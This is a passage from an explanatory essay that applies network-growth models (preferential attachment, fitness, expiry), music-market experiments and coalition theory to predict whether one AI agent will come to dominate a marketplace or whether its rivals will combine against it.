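| 5 | 6 with everyone |

The agents' preferences are the same in every row. Every other agent wants to work with agent 6, and agent 6's capacity determines how many of them can. The population forms layers of similar ability when there is room for one partner, and a single hub when there is room for all. The size of agent 6's lead in ability hardly matters. If its ability were only 5.1, it would still be every other agent's first choice and, with enough capacity, would still partner with all of them.

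The kind of work also matters, at least when agents can pay one another. Multiplying the abilities suits jobs where one weak partner spoils the result. Other jobs need only one good partner, as when two agents look for the same bug and either can find it. If a pair produces only as much as its better member would alone, agent 5 adds nothing when paired with agent 6, and the sorted pairs produce 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 in total. If agents 6, 5 and 4 each take one of the weaker agents, the total is 15. The weaker agents can then afford to pay for a strong partner, and the layers break up even though each agent still has only one partner.

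### Why partner choice often changes little

Many animals hunt or defend themselves together, but biologists have found no evidence that chimpanzees or carnivores compete for good partners in their group hunts. The hunters seem to do whatever is best for them at the time. *Nothing better to do?* (Ecoffet, Bredeche and André, 2021) offers an explanation. Partner choice requires several opportunities to compare, and an opportunity often consists of both a partner and something to do together, so having plenty of willing partners doesn't help if prey is scarce.

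They tested this by simulating 100 individuals that moved between patches of food. Individuals could see how many others were on a patch and how cooperative they had recently been, and a patch was best shared by two. After 1,500 generations, cooperation beyond immediate self-interest had evolved only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for every pair to have its own. With fewer patches, individuals crowded together because they had nowhere better to go. An extra partner was then a nuisance, so individuals gained nothing by attracting one. Lionesses likewise often hunt in groups larger than is best for them.

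Adding potential partners could prevent cooperation from evolving. With 20 patches, cooperation evolved only when there were more than about 2 individuals and fewer than about 40. It also failed to evolve when the best group size was three or more, because one member's effort makes less difference to the quality of a larger group.

The simulation measured cooperation rather than each individual's number of partners, so it can't show directly whether a hub would form. It does suggest another explanation for a crowd around one AI agent. When idle agents greatly outnumber jobs, they will gather around whichever agent has work to give out, however good that agent is. This crowd would look like popularity in a count of links, but if the partners left once jobs became plentiful, that would show they had come for the work.

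### When the best agent can be copied

Some organisms serve many partners. Noë describes how plants trade with huge numbers of fungi and bacteria at the same time, and how they can accept many partners and later cut off those that deliver too little. A cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, can have more than 2,000 interactions a day, but it works from one small territory, so even a very busy cleaner is a local hub. Fish that range widely can visit several cleaners, and they get faster and better service than fish whose range includes only one.

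An AI agent's operator can copy it, along with its instructions and notes, and run the copies wherever there is computing power. The operator can therefore buy more capacity, with no natural limit such as one partner or 2,000 a day. This is the most important difference between agents and the people in Stallen and colleagues' experiment, whose sorting into layers depended on each having a single partner. Among agents that can be copied cheaply, a single hub is more likely than the research on people and animals suggests. If the copies are registered separately, the hub will show up in a count by operator but not in a count by agent.

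Copying also helps rivals that rent the same model. A leader with no other advantage is then like the vervet that had to share her role, and it may lose most of its profit to outbidding. Copying strengthens a lead when rivals can't reproduce what makes the agent better, such as private data or a long record with customers.

Cost and speed also limit how widely a more accurate agent gets used. Somebody has to pay for the computing power each copy uses. If agent A gets 85 spreadsheets in 100 right and a rival gets 80 right at a tenth of the price, many customers will choose the rival. A slow agent can also lose work to a slightly worse one that replies at once, especially when an orchestrator can't continue without the answer.

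A less obvious limit is context, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. A copy working for one customer does not automatically have access to what another copy has learned from a different customer. Someone has to save the lesson in shared notes, and each copy has to use some of its context to read it. Confidentiality may rule out sharing altogether. Agent A could therefore have ten thousand customers and still have less information about any one of them than a rival that has worked for that customer for a year. Customers with unusual files have good reason to stay with such a rival.

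Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send to a model in a given time, have the most direct effect on capacity. An operator that reaches its limit must delay new customers or turn them away, and those customers go to the next-best agent, as agent 3 does in the table when agent 6 has room for only two. A higher limit would bring some of them back. An analyst needs to count the requests an agent turned down as well as the jobs it did to tell whether its share has stopped growing because demand has levelled off or because the agent is full.

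## When an early lead grows and when it fades

The six agents in the matching example all chose partners at once. On a real platform, agents arrive one after another, and later arrivals can often see whom earlier ones chose. If they prefer partners who are already popular, an agent that gets ahead early may stay ahead only because of its early lead.

Researchers described this kind of feedback long before AI agents existed. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon explained how a rich-get-richer rule leads to very unequal outcomes. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which he named the Matthew effect. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, who studied how scientists cite one another, described the process mathematically and called it cumulative advantage. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), earlier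 models such as Price's already contained the key rule of the 1999 model that made the subject famous.

### How preferential attachment makes hubs

The 1999 model comes from Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. Nodes join a network one at a time, and each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing nodes. If kᵢ is the number of links that node *i* already has, then

chance of picking node *i* = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

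A node with ten links is therefore ten times as likely to get the next one as a node with a single link.

Suppose the nodes are agents and each newcomer picks one partner. Agents A and B start out linked to each other, and agent C picks A at random. A now has two links while B and C have one each, so agent D picks A with a chance of one half. If it does, A has three links out of a total count of six, and its chance with the next newcomer is still one half. If D picks B instead, A's chance drops to a third. A's chance therefore never rises above one half, even if every newcomer picks it.

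This happens because newcomers bring links of their own. Each new link counts once for the agent picked and once for the newcomer, so after *t* arrivals the counts add up to about 2t. An agent with *k* links then gains k/2t links per arrival on average. Solving that equation gives

k = √(t / tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the step at which the agent arrived. After 10,000 arrivals, the first agent has about 100 links, the hundredth has about 10, and the five-thousandth has between one and two. The first agent then has links to 1 percent of the population, but after a million arrivals it has links to only 0.1 percent. Its lead keeps growing while its share shrinks.

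The result is a few hubs of different sizes and no single winner. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz found an exact solution for the case where each agent arrives with one link. In their solution, two-thirds of the agents have only that link, fewer than 2 percent have ten or more, and about one in 5,000 has a hundred or more. This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in links makes agents rarer by the same factor, here about a thousand.

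Barabási and Albert also tested whether the model needs both growth and preference. When newcomers picked at random, very popular nodes almost disappeared. When no new nodes joined, the power law appeared only at first, and eventually every node was linked to every other. Agents on a marketplace can hire the same partner repeatedly, so a closed population would not reach that limit. If agents gave out work in proportion to past jobs, each agent's expected share of the work would stay the same.

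### One exponent, three outcomes

Choosers may respond to popularity more weakly or more strongly than this. Krapivsky and colleagues let the chance of a new link grow as k^g, where *g* measures the strength of the response. The table compares an agent with 100 links to an agent with one.

| g | New links for the agent with 100, per new link for the agent with 1 | Most popular agent after t arrivals |
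|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | grows as (ln t)² |
| 1 | 100 | grows as √t |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | has a link to nearly every other agent |

When g is below 1, the popular agent gains more links than its rival, but not a hundred times as many, so the ratio between them shrinks and inequality stays mild. When g is exactly 1, the ratio holds steady on average, which produces the heavy tail of the Barabási–Albert model. When g is above 1, the ratio grows, and one agent eventually gets almost all the links. If g is above 2, there is some chance that every newcomer links to the first agent. For g = 3, the formula gives a chance of about 27 percent.

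These results describe very large networks, and a young platform may not be that large yet. A network with g slightly above 1 can show an ordinary power law for a long time before a winner emerges, so an analyst who sees several hubs today can't rule out that one will dominate later.

The g = 1 case is also sensitive to small changes in the rule. *Organization of Growing Random Networks* points out that changing just one group's chances of being picked can change the whole tail of the link distribution. Suppose agents with only one link are half as likely to be picked as the rule implies, and nothing else changes. The number of links held by the most popular agent then grows as roughly t^0.62 instead of t^0.5. After a million arrivals, that is about five times as many links, if the two cases are otherwise comparable. A platform's treatment of newcomers, such as whether it guarantees them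 some exposure, can therefore affect how many links its most popular agent gains.

### Estimating the exponent from a platform's logs

Counting each agent's links is a poor way to estimate g. Krapivsky and colleagues found that values between about 0.8 and 1 give nearly the same distribution for agents with up to a thousand links. The most cited of the 783,339 scientific papers they studied had 8,904 citations, which fitted both g ≈ 0.86 and a version of the model with g = 1. A heavy tail also doesn't prove that popularity matters, since large enough differences in quality can produce one too.

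Logs of individual choices are much more informative. In *Choosing to Grow a Graph*, Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018) treat each new link as a choice from a list of candidates. For every hire, the analyst needs to know which candidates were available, how many links each had then, and which one the chooser picked. The estimate of g is the value that makes the recorded choices most likely. Standard software can find this value by fitting a conditional logit model, a common tool for studying consumer choice, with the logarithm of each candidate's link count as an input.

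Suppose a search shows five agents, one with 20 past jobs and four with 5 each. The chance of picking the busiest agent is

20^g / (20^g + 4 × 5^g)

The chance that a chooser hires the busiest agent is 20 percent if g is 0, 33 percent if g is 0.5, 50 percent if g is 1 and 67 percent if g is 1.5. If choosers hire the busiest agent in half of many such searches, g is about 1.

It would be worth estimating g twice, once using only the candidates each search displayed and once using every agent on the platform. The first estimate measures how choosers respond to popularity. The second also includes the effect of the platform's ranking, which may show popular agents more often, much as the administrator favoured prominent types in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks of language-model agents. If only the second estimate is above 1, the ranking is the likely cause of any runaway lead.

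A rougher method needs only two snapshots. In *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) estimated an exponent relating the links a node had after the first 75 percent of a network's links had formed to the links it gained later. The exponent was below 1 in 70 percent of the 47 online networks they studied, including networks of ratings, messages and online friendships. It was above 1 in the rest, which included networks of people who met or wrote papers together. Agents that repeatedly hire one another may have more in common with this second group. The study excluded networks with fewer than 10,000 links, so a small marketplace may not have enough data for this method.

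Both methods can go wrong when something other than popularity affects the choice:

- **Ability.** Good agents have more past jobs and also win more new ones, so ignoring ability makes g look too high. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017), in *PAFit*, describe software that estimates the effect of popularity together with a separate attractiveness score for each node. In a network of scientists who had worked together, they found that both mattered, and that the effect of popularity was close to g = 1.
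- **Age.** *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* measured g in a citation network as 0.85 when it ignored the age of the papers and 1.14 when it included age. Older papers had more citations but were less attractive for their age, and the two effects partly cancelled. Agents that run on ageing models could show the same pattern.
- **Personal contacts.** On the photo-sharing site Flickr, Overgoor and colleagues found that popularity mattered much less once they accounted for people linking to friends of friends.

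The exponent g may also change over time, but *Identifying time dependence in network growth* (2020) notes that most methods assume it is constant. An analyst can check for this by estimating g separately for each month, and should do so after the platform changes its ranking.

### When the newcomer is better

In the Barabási–Albert model, the oldest nodes win because all nodes are equally attractive. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, gave each node a fitness ηᵢ, a fixed number that multiplies its popularity:

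chance of picking node *i* = ηᵢkᵢ / (η₁k₁ + η₂k₂ + … + ηₙkₙ)

If each newcomer makes one link, an agent's links now grow as

k = (t / tᵢ)^(ηᵢ/C)

where C is a constant that depends on how fitness varies across the population. A fitter agent has a larger power, so it can overtake an older one, but this may take a very long time.

Suppose an agent of fitness 0.6 arrives at step 1 and an agent of fitness 1 arrives at step 100. They have equally many links when

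(t / 100)^(1/C) = t^(0.6/C)

The constant C cancels, which leaves t/100 = t^0.6, or t^0.4 = 100, so t = 100,000. If the agents' fitnesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255, and the average numbers of links are as follows.

| Arrivals so far | Older agent, fitness 0.6 | Better agent, fitness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 82 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 246 | 246 |
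| 1,000,000 | 739 | 1,539 |

A worse agent would lead for almost all of the first 100,000 arrivals, so an observer might conclude that ability didn't matter. The better agent would catch up in a little over three months on a platform that gains a thousand agents a day, but it would need 27 years on one that gains ten a day, and neither agent would still be in use by then.

The crossover is very sensitive to the gap in fitness. The better agent would overtake the older one after about 720 arrivals if the older one had a fitness of 0.3, but only after ten billion if it had a fitness of 0.8. Fitness measures how much more often choosers pick one agent than another that is equally popular, which isn't the same as ability. Agent A's five-point lead in the spreadsheet marketplace would give it only a tiny advantage if choosers responded in proportion to success rates, but a huge one if they always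 hired the agent with the best test score.

Bianconi and Barabási later argued in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* that a single node can keep a fixed share of all links however large the network grows. They describe three phases. In the first, all nodes are equally fit and the oldest lead. In the second, fitness varies and fitter nodes overtake older ones, but even the leader's share shrinks towards zero as the network grows. In the third, which they call winner-takes-all, the fittest node's share stops shrinking. This happens when nodes close to the highest possible fitness are rare enough that an exceptional node has few close rivals. In their simulations of this phase, the leader's share held steady as the network grew from 1,000 to 100,000 nodes.

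The third phase exists, but in its usual version, where fitness has an upper limit that no node quite reaches, it has no permanent single winner. Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016) later proved this in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes*. A fixed share of the links does gather among the fittest nodes. In one of the paper's examples, that share is half of all the links that newcomers make. But a growing number of ever-fitter nodes divide it, and the largest node's part eventually shrinks to zero.

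Both results can be useful for a forecast. The proof applies to networks that grow without end, and the decline can be too slow to notice in a population of 100,000. One agent could therefore hold a large share for the whole period that a forecast covers, even though it eventually loses that share in the model. It may not be the best agent available at the time, since a fitter one may have arrived recently and still have few links.

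### Eight versions of one music market

The models assume that choosers follow popularity, but logs can't fully separate the effect of popularity from that of quality. An experiment can separate them by running the same market several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

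The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. A song's downloads in the independent group measured its appeal, and differences between the eight worlds showed how much its success depended on chance.

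The team did this twice with different participants. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports the effects in more detail.

| | Random order, counts visible | Sorted by popularity, counts visible |
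|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient for downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

All eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group in both experiments. In the second, the independent group's Gini was only 0.19. Visible popularity also made success harder to predict. The same song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher in the sorted experiment than in the unsorted one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

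Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The others could rank almost anywhere. One song came first in one world and 40th in another, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*.

The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because sorting the songs also gave the leaders the best position on the page and the participants differed (36 percent were female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second). But the comparison within each experiment is sound, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. The language-model populations that chose among 48 songs showed the same rise in inequality, from a higher starting point.

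In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 mostly older people, who listened to about twice as many songs each. Inequality was about as high as in the second experiment, but success seemed more predictable. The researchers suspect that more listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. An orchestrator of AI agents could go much further by giving all 48 candidates the same test job, if the job uses few resources. Orchestrators that rely on job counts instead would be in much the same position as the teenagers.

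False popularity can become real, too. *Leading the Herd Astray* reversed the popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not come true for the market as a whole. An operator that buys fake jobs for its agent could hope for a similar effect.

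### When links end and better agents arrive

In the basic models, nodes never leave and links last forever. Citations are permanent, but an agent's job may end within minutes, and its operator may shut it down within a year.

Departures make large hubs rarer. Moore, Ghoshal and Newman, in *Exact solutions for models of evolving networks*, found that a growing network keeps its power law when nodes also leave, but the tail becomes steeper as the departure rate approaches the arrival rate. The equations in *Preferential survival in models of complex ad hoc networks* (2007) help to explain this. If nodes leave at random, a surviving node still gains links at the same average rate, because having fewer competitors makes up for the links it loses when partners leave. Large hubs become rarer because few nodes survive long enough to become one. With no departures, about one agent in 100 has at least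 ten times as many links as a newcomer. If one agent leaves for every two that arrive, about one in 10,000 does. These figures probably overstate the effect on a real marketplace, because operators have little reason to shut down an agent with many customers.

Age can have a similar effect without anyone leaving. Suppose an agent's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to its number of links divided by its age raised to the power *a*. According to *A Stochastic Evolutionary Model Exhibiting Power-Law Behaviour with an Exponential Cutoff*, earlier research found that the heavy tail survives if *a* is below 1 and disappears if it is above 1. At *a* = 1, an agent ten times as old as another needs ten times as many links to have the same chance of gaining a new one.

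Whether a lead grows or fades depends on g, and either change can happen much faster when links expire. Suppose two agents hold 80 and 20 percent of the contracts on a platform, and clients replace each contract that ends. If g is 0.5, the leader wins only 67 percent of the replacements, so its share falls. If g is 1.5, it wins 89 percent and its share rises. Without expiry, the old contracts would remain in the count and slow the change in either direction.

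Expiry also helps a better newcomer. Suppose an older agent of fitness 0.6 has ten contracts for every one held by a newer agent of fitness 1, and g is 1. If contracts last a month on average and clients replace them as they end, the newer agent catches up in about four months. If contracts never ended, it would catch up only after the total number of contracts had grown nearly sixtyfold. Catching up faster depends on clients judging popularity by current contracts. A platform that displays lifetime totals still counts the older agent's expired contracts.

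Better agents will probably keep arriving, since developers keep releasing better models. In the fitness model, these newcomers threaten any leader, but *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) notes that the model treats each node's fitness as constant. An agent whose operator switches it to a newer model may become fitter and still keep its customers and its record. Suppose the older agent in the crossover example gets such an upgrade after 1,000 arrivals, when it has 27 links and its rival has 6. If the upgrade raises the older agent's fitness from 0.6 to 1, matching its rival's, both agents' links then grow at the same proportional rate. The older agent keeps more than four times as many links as its rival, and the crossover never happens.

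## When agents join the strongest and when they combine against it

In models of network growth, each newcomer picks a partner, but agents never act together. Real agents that are losing work to a leader could combine against it by pooling their customers, refusing to deal with it, or voting it off a platform they run jointly. They could also give up competing and join it. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied this choice for decades, mostly among people, parties and states.

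### What makes a coalition stable

A cooperative game consists of a set of agents and the amount each possible coalition of them could earn. Members of a coalition can make binding agreements about how to split their earnings. A split is stable if no group of agents could all do better by breaking away, and the core is the set of all stable splits.

Suppose three agents are bidding for a $100 contract, any two of them can do the job, and a third adds nothing. If A and B agree on $50 each, C can offer B $60 and keep $40. A can then offer C $50. No split ends the counteroffers, so the core is empty. A stable split would have to give every pair at least $100, which is $300 across the three pairs. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only $200.

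If all three agents could earn $180 while a pair could still earn only $100, a split of $60 each would be in the core, because any two agents would get $120 between them, more than they could earn by leaving.

The Shapley value measures what each agent contributes. Imagine the agents joining one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the amount its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. If v(C) is what group C earns, |C| is the group's size and n is the number of agents, then agent *i*'s value is the sum, over every group C that does not contain *i*, of

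[ |C|! (n − 1 − |C|)! / n! ] × [ v(C with *i*) − v(C) ]

Suppose four agents have 3, 4, 5 and 10 votes, and a group with more than half of the 22 votes wins a prize. If the agents join one at a time in random order, the agent with 10 votes completes a winning group when it joins second or third. If it joins first, its 10 votes are too few to win, and if it joins last, the others have already won with 12. Its Shapley value is therefore half the prize, and each of the others has a sixth.

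A hedonic game involves no money. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own group. The six agents that paired off by ability were playing a hedonic game limited to pairs, and their arrangement was stable because they all agreed on who was best. Without such agreement, there may be no stable arrangement. Suppose A most wants to work with B, B with C, and C with A, and each would rather work with either of the others than alone or as a trio. Whichever two pair up, one of them would prefer the agent left out, who would accept. Agents with preferences like these would keep changing partners, and no hub would last.

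### When strength is a disadvantage

In the 1950s the sociologist Theodore Caplow predicted that in a group of three, the two weaker members may unite against the strongest if together they can overpower it. Early experiments tested this with a board game in which players moved at speeds set by weights of 3, 2 and 2. The strongest player would always win if everyone played alone, but any two players could combine their weights and share the prize. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one such experiment the strongest player joined a coalition in 28.9 percent of cases, and each weaker player did so in more than 85 percent.

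Many of the older experiments were small, and in some the players bargained over imaginary money. Wissink and colleagues ran larger ones with real payments. Three landowners held 4, 3 and 2 acres, and a developer would pay €100,000 for at least 5 acres. Any two could make the sale, so owning 4 acres gave no more bargaining power than owning 2. The two smallest owners made the deal in 35 of 52 groups of students and 52 of 80 groups recruited online. The largest owner was part of only 45 of the 132 deals, compared with the 88 expected from random pairing.

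This is probably because people expect pay to match contributions. The largest owner claimed about €61,000 in its opening offers, and the other two seem to have expected such a claim. Only 11 percent of their opening offers went to the largest owner. Asking for less seems to have helped. The largest owner got into the deal in 20 of the 32 groups where it claimed less than the middle owner did, compared with 25 of the other 100.

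An AI agent's operator can lower its price, so a strong agent need not be left out in the same way. The landowners' extra acres were worth nothing to the buyer, whereas a more capable agent often produces better work. The experiment therefore applies best to agents that need only reach some threshold together, such as a majority of votes or enough computing power for a job. Wissink and colleagues mention earlier research in which coalitions changed a lot over 10 to 70 rounds of play, so agents that bargain thousands of times may not behave like people who bargain once.

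The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that coalition members divide the gains in proportion to what each contributes. Political scientists have tested this on coalition governments by comparing each party's share of ministries with its share of the coalition's seats. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025) write that studies of postwar Western Europe repeatedly found the shares to be fairly proportional, with large parties getting slightly less than their proportional share. Bargaining theory had predicted that the prime minister's party would get more than its share. *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* explains the pattern with a model in which the negotiations must include everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority, including actors inside the parties. The landowners' deals favored smaller members more strongly. When the largest owner sold with the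 smallest, it supplied two-thirds of the land and received about 55 percent of the money.

How members split the gains matters for the second step of the snowball loop, in which being chosen brings resources. If members split the gains in exact proportion to strength and reinvest them, they all grow at the same rate, so the leader pulls away from outsiders but not from its partners. If small members get more than their proportional share, they slowly catch up with the leader.

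The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that a coalition competing for a fixed prize should be only just large enough to win. Once a group has 51 of 100 votes, another member adds nothing to the prize but takes a share of it, so a snowballing coalition should stop growing at a bare majority. Riker's argument fits the landowners well, since about two-thirds of their deals involved exactly the five acres required. It often doesn't fit real governments, because some include parties they don't need and others rule without a majority. A coalition of agents that earns more with every added member would also have no reason to stop at a bare majority.

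### When members can expel one another

In Riker's theory, members of a winning coalition can rely on keeping their share. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin dropped that assumption in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), where members cannot make binding promises not to expel each other later.

Suppose four agents with strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10 run a marketplace and divide its fees in proportion to strength. Any group with more than half the total strength can expel the others, and those who remain can then do the same. We can find the outcome by starting with the smallest groups.

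- **Two agents.** The stronger one has more than half of the strength and expels the other. Every agent should avoid ending up as the weaker half of a pair.
- **Agents 3, 4 and 5.** None of them has more than half of 12. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would be the next to go, so it refuses. This group is stable.
- **Agent 10 with any two others.** The other two have at most 9 between them, so agent 10 expels them both.
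- **All four.** Agents 3, 4 and 5 have 12 of the 22 and can expel agent 10. Doing so raises each one's share by 83 percent, and they can trust the resulting group to last.

The three weaker agents therefore exclude the strongest. They can rely on one another only because, if any two of them formed a pair, the weaker of the two would be unsafe.

If the strongest agent has strength *z* instead of 10, it can expel everyone else by itself once *z* exceeds 12, the combined strength of the other three. When *z* is between 5 and 12, the three weaker agents have the majority, and their group remains stable because its stability depends only on their own strengths. Some groups of three that include the strongest agent are also stable when *z* is below 9, but the weaker agents get larger shares without it. At exactly 12, neither side has a majority and all four stay. The strongest agent therefore gains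 nothing by growing from 6 to 11, but it gets everything if it then grows to 13.

The outcome also depends on how strength is spread among the weaker agents.

| Strengths | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8 and 10 |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | all four |
| 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 |

In the third row, agent 5 has improved to 8. It now outweighs agents 3 and 4 combined, so they can no longer safely join it against agent 10. Agent 10 returns to the coalition because agents 3 and 8 together can hold it in check, and agent 4 loses its place although its strength hasn't changed. In the fourth row, the three weaker agents have a combined strength of 21 and could expel agent 20, but agent 11 would then expel the other two. Those two foresee this and don't join agent 11, so all four agents stay.

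In the last row, agent 10 from the original group permanently reduces its strength to 4.5. This makes it a cheaper partner than agent 5, and it receives 39 percent of the fees instead of nothing. Agent 5 would then have a reason to weaken itself as well. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) cites an extension of the model in which agents destroy some of their own power to make their alliances credible. The operator of a dominant AI agent could do something similar by giving up voting rights or permissions, provided it could not quietly take them back.

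These results rest on the strong assumptions that strengths never change, a group's strength is the sum of its members', and the stronger side always wins. They also assume that expelled agents get nothing and cannot return, and that every member can foresee all later moves. AI agents would often violate the first two assumptions, since an operator can upgrade its agent at any time, and ten mediocre agents may fail at a problem that one good agent solves.

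People don't look as far ahead as the model assumes. Students at the University of Hawaii played a version of the game with strengths of 20, 35 and 45, for which the model predicts that all three players stay. At first, more than half of the games ended with one player taking everything, because players accepted deals with someone who then expelled them. All three stayed in about 30 percent of the early games and 40 percent of the later ones, so experience helped only somewhat. Shortsighted AI agents could make the same mistake with a strong partner, and power would then concentrate even where the model predicts a balance.

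Polborn and Polborn relax the assumption that the stronger side always wins. In their model, attackers with combined strength *a* beat defenders with combined strength *d* with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α)

where a larger α makes strength more decisive. Take the students' strengths again, with α = 2. The two stronger agents have a 94 percent chance of removing the weakest. They then turn on each other, and the middle agent has a 38 percent chance of beating the strongest. Its overall chance of ending up with everything is therefore about 35.5 percent, slightly better than its 35 percent share in peace. The strongest agent's chance is 59 percent, compared with a 45 percent share. Both agree to the attack, even though each knows that the other will turn on it.

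Polborn and Polborn also let an agent start a fight without first finding an ally. The middle agent can attack the strongest, and the weakest may then prefer to help, because otherwise it will probably face the strongest alone. When agents can attack with or without an ally arranged beforehand, stable arrangements among three agents are rare. Their main illustration is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then allied with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and finally turned on these three newer allies.

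An experiment at Wuhan University suggests that the ability to make binding promises can determine whether others accept a strong partner. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) gave one player in each group of four either 7 or 9 votes and the others 4 each. A coalition with a majority of the votes won a prize. The strong player needed only one partner, while the weak players could win without it only if all three united. Game theorists call this an apex game. In *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, Oliver treats it as a collective action problem, since the weak players can either compete to partner with the strong one or all cooperate against it.

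In some sessions, players agreed on the coalition and the split at the same time. The strong player's Shapley value was one half with either 7 or 9 votes, and the two extra votes did not significantly change how often it was on the winning side. In other sessions, players chose the coalition first and settled the split afterwards, which required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. In a pair, a player with 7 votes has 64 percent of the votes and needs its partner's consent, while a player with 9 has 69 percent and can keep the whole prize. With delayed splits, the strong player was on the winning side significantly less often with 9 votes than with 7, and its average earnings fell. Letting players announce beforehand how they meant to divide the prize did not solve the problem, because the announcements were not binding.

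Agents 3, 4, 5 and 10 are also playing an apex game, so binding promises would change their outcome too. Agent 10, the strongest, would no longer be shut out, because it could guarantee agent 3 a share of 30 percent, more than the 25 percent agent 3 gets in the group of weaker agents. Agents 4 and 5 could make counteroffers, and since the core is empty, no one can predict where the bidding would end.

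### States and foragers

Scholars of international relations call it "balancing" when states combine against the strongest state, and "bandwagoning" when they join it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance, because no higher authority protects them from a state that becomes dominant. Stephen Walt replied in the 1980s that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as strength. Walt expected very weak states to bandwagon more often, since they can do little to change the outcome and may suffer for opposing the winner. Randall Schweller objected that this research looked mainly at states seeking safety, and that states also join the stronger side to share in its gains.

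Balancing has less historical support than Waltz's theory suggests. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight state systems from more than 2,000 years of history and found no general tendency towards balance; one state often came to dominate.

Walt's and Schweller's arguments fit AI agents better than Waltz's, since most agents can't harm the ones they outperform. A more capable agent is a better supplier, so customers have a reason to bandwagon for gain. The operators of competing agents could lose their income, so they have a reason to balance. The same agent could therefore attract more and more customers while its rivals combine against it. Customers might start to balance too if the leading agent could raise prices at will or cut them off.

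Human foragers seem to have combined against the strongest within their own groups. Most known hunter-gatherer societies have weak leaders and treat the main political actors as equals, whereas great apes live in steep hierarchies. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers stay equal because the rest of the group unites in a levelling coalition against anyone who tries to dominate it.

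*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) simulates how such a coalition could arise without anyone planning it. Individuals of very different fighting ability get into disputes. Bystanders who notice a dispute may take a side, and are more likely to help someone they feel attached to. Winning together strengthens an attachment, fighting on opposite sides weakens it, and all attachments fade with time. With larger groups, more members noticing each dispute, or longer memories, the simulations shift suddenly from no alliances to at least one whose members always support each other.

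In a longer version of the simulation, individuals died and newcomers took on the attachments of a parent or role model. Larger alliances won more disputes, so their members were more successful and had more imitators, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations, this snowballing could bring the whole group into one alliance. That took power away from the strongest individuals, and everyone did about equally well despite large differences in ability.

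The result depends heavily on how Gavrilets and colleagues calculate a side's strength. They multiply the members' average ability by the square of the number of members, so size matters much more than ability. Three agents with abilities of 3, 4 and 5 have a combined strength of 4 × 3² = 36. A lone opponent would need a strength above 36 to be the favourite, compared with 12 in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

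In some simulations, the large alliance fell apart soon after the last outsider had joined, because its members then had only one another to fight. Gavrilets and colleagues left out any weighing of costs and benefits. They warn against applying the model to people today, and note that nobody has established whether real apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the sudden shift. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes another model with a similar shift, and objects that the earlier one does not link attachments to language or other proposed causes of equality.

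Equality did not last in human history either. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that once a few people controlled weapons, food and information, having more allies no longer decided conflicts. Some AI agents may be in a similar position to those few people, because the operator of a very capable agent can also run thousands of copies of it. The agent would then have the same advantage of numbers that foragers had against a single strong man.

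### What favours snowballing over resistance

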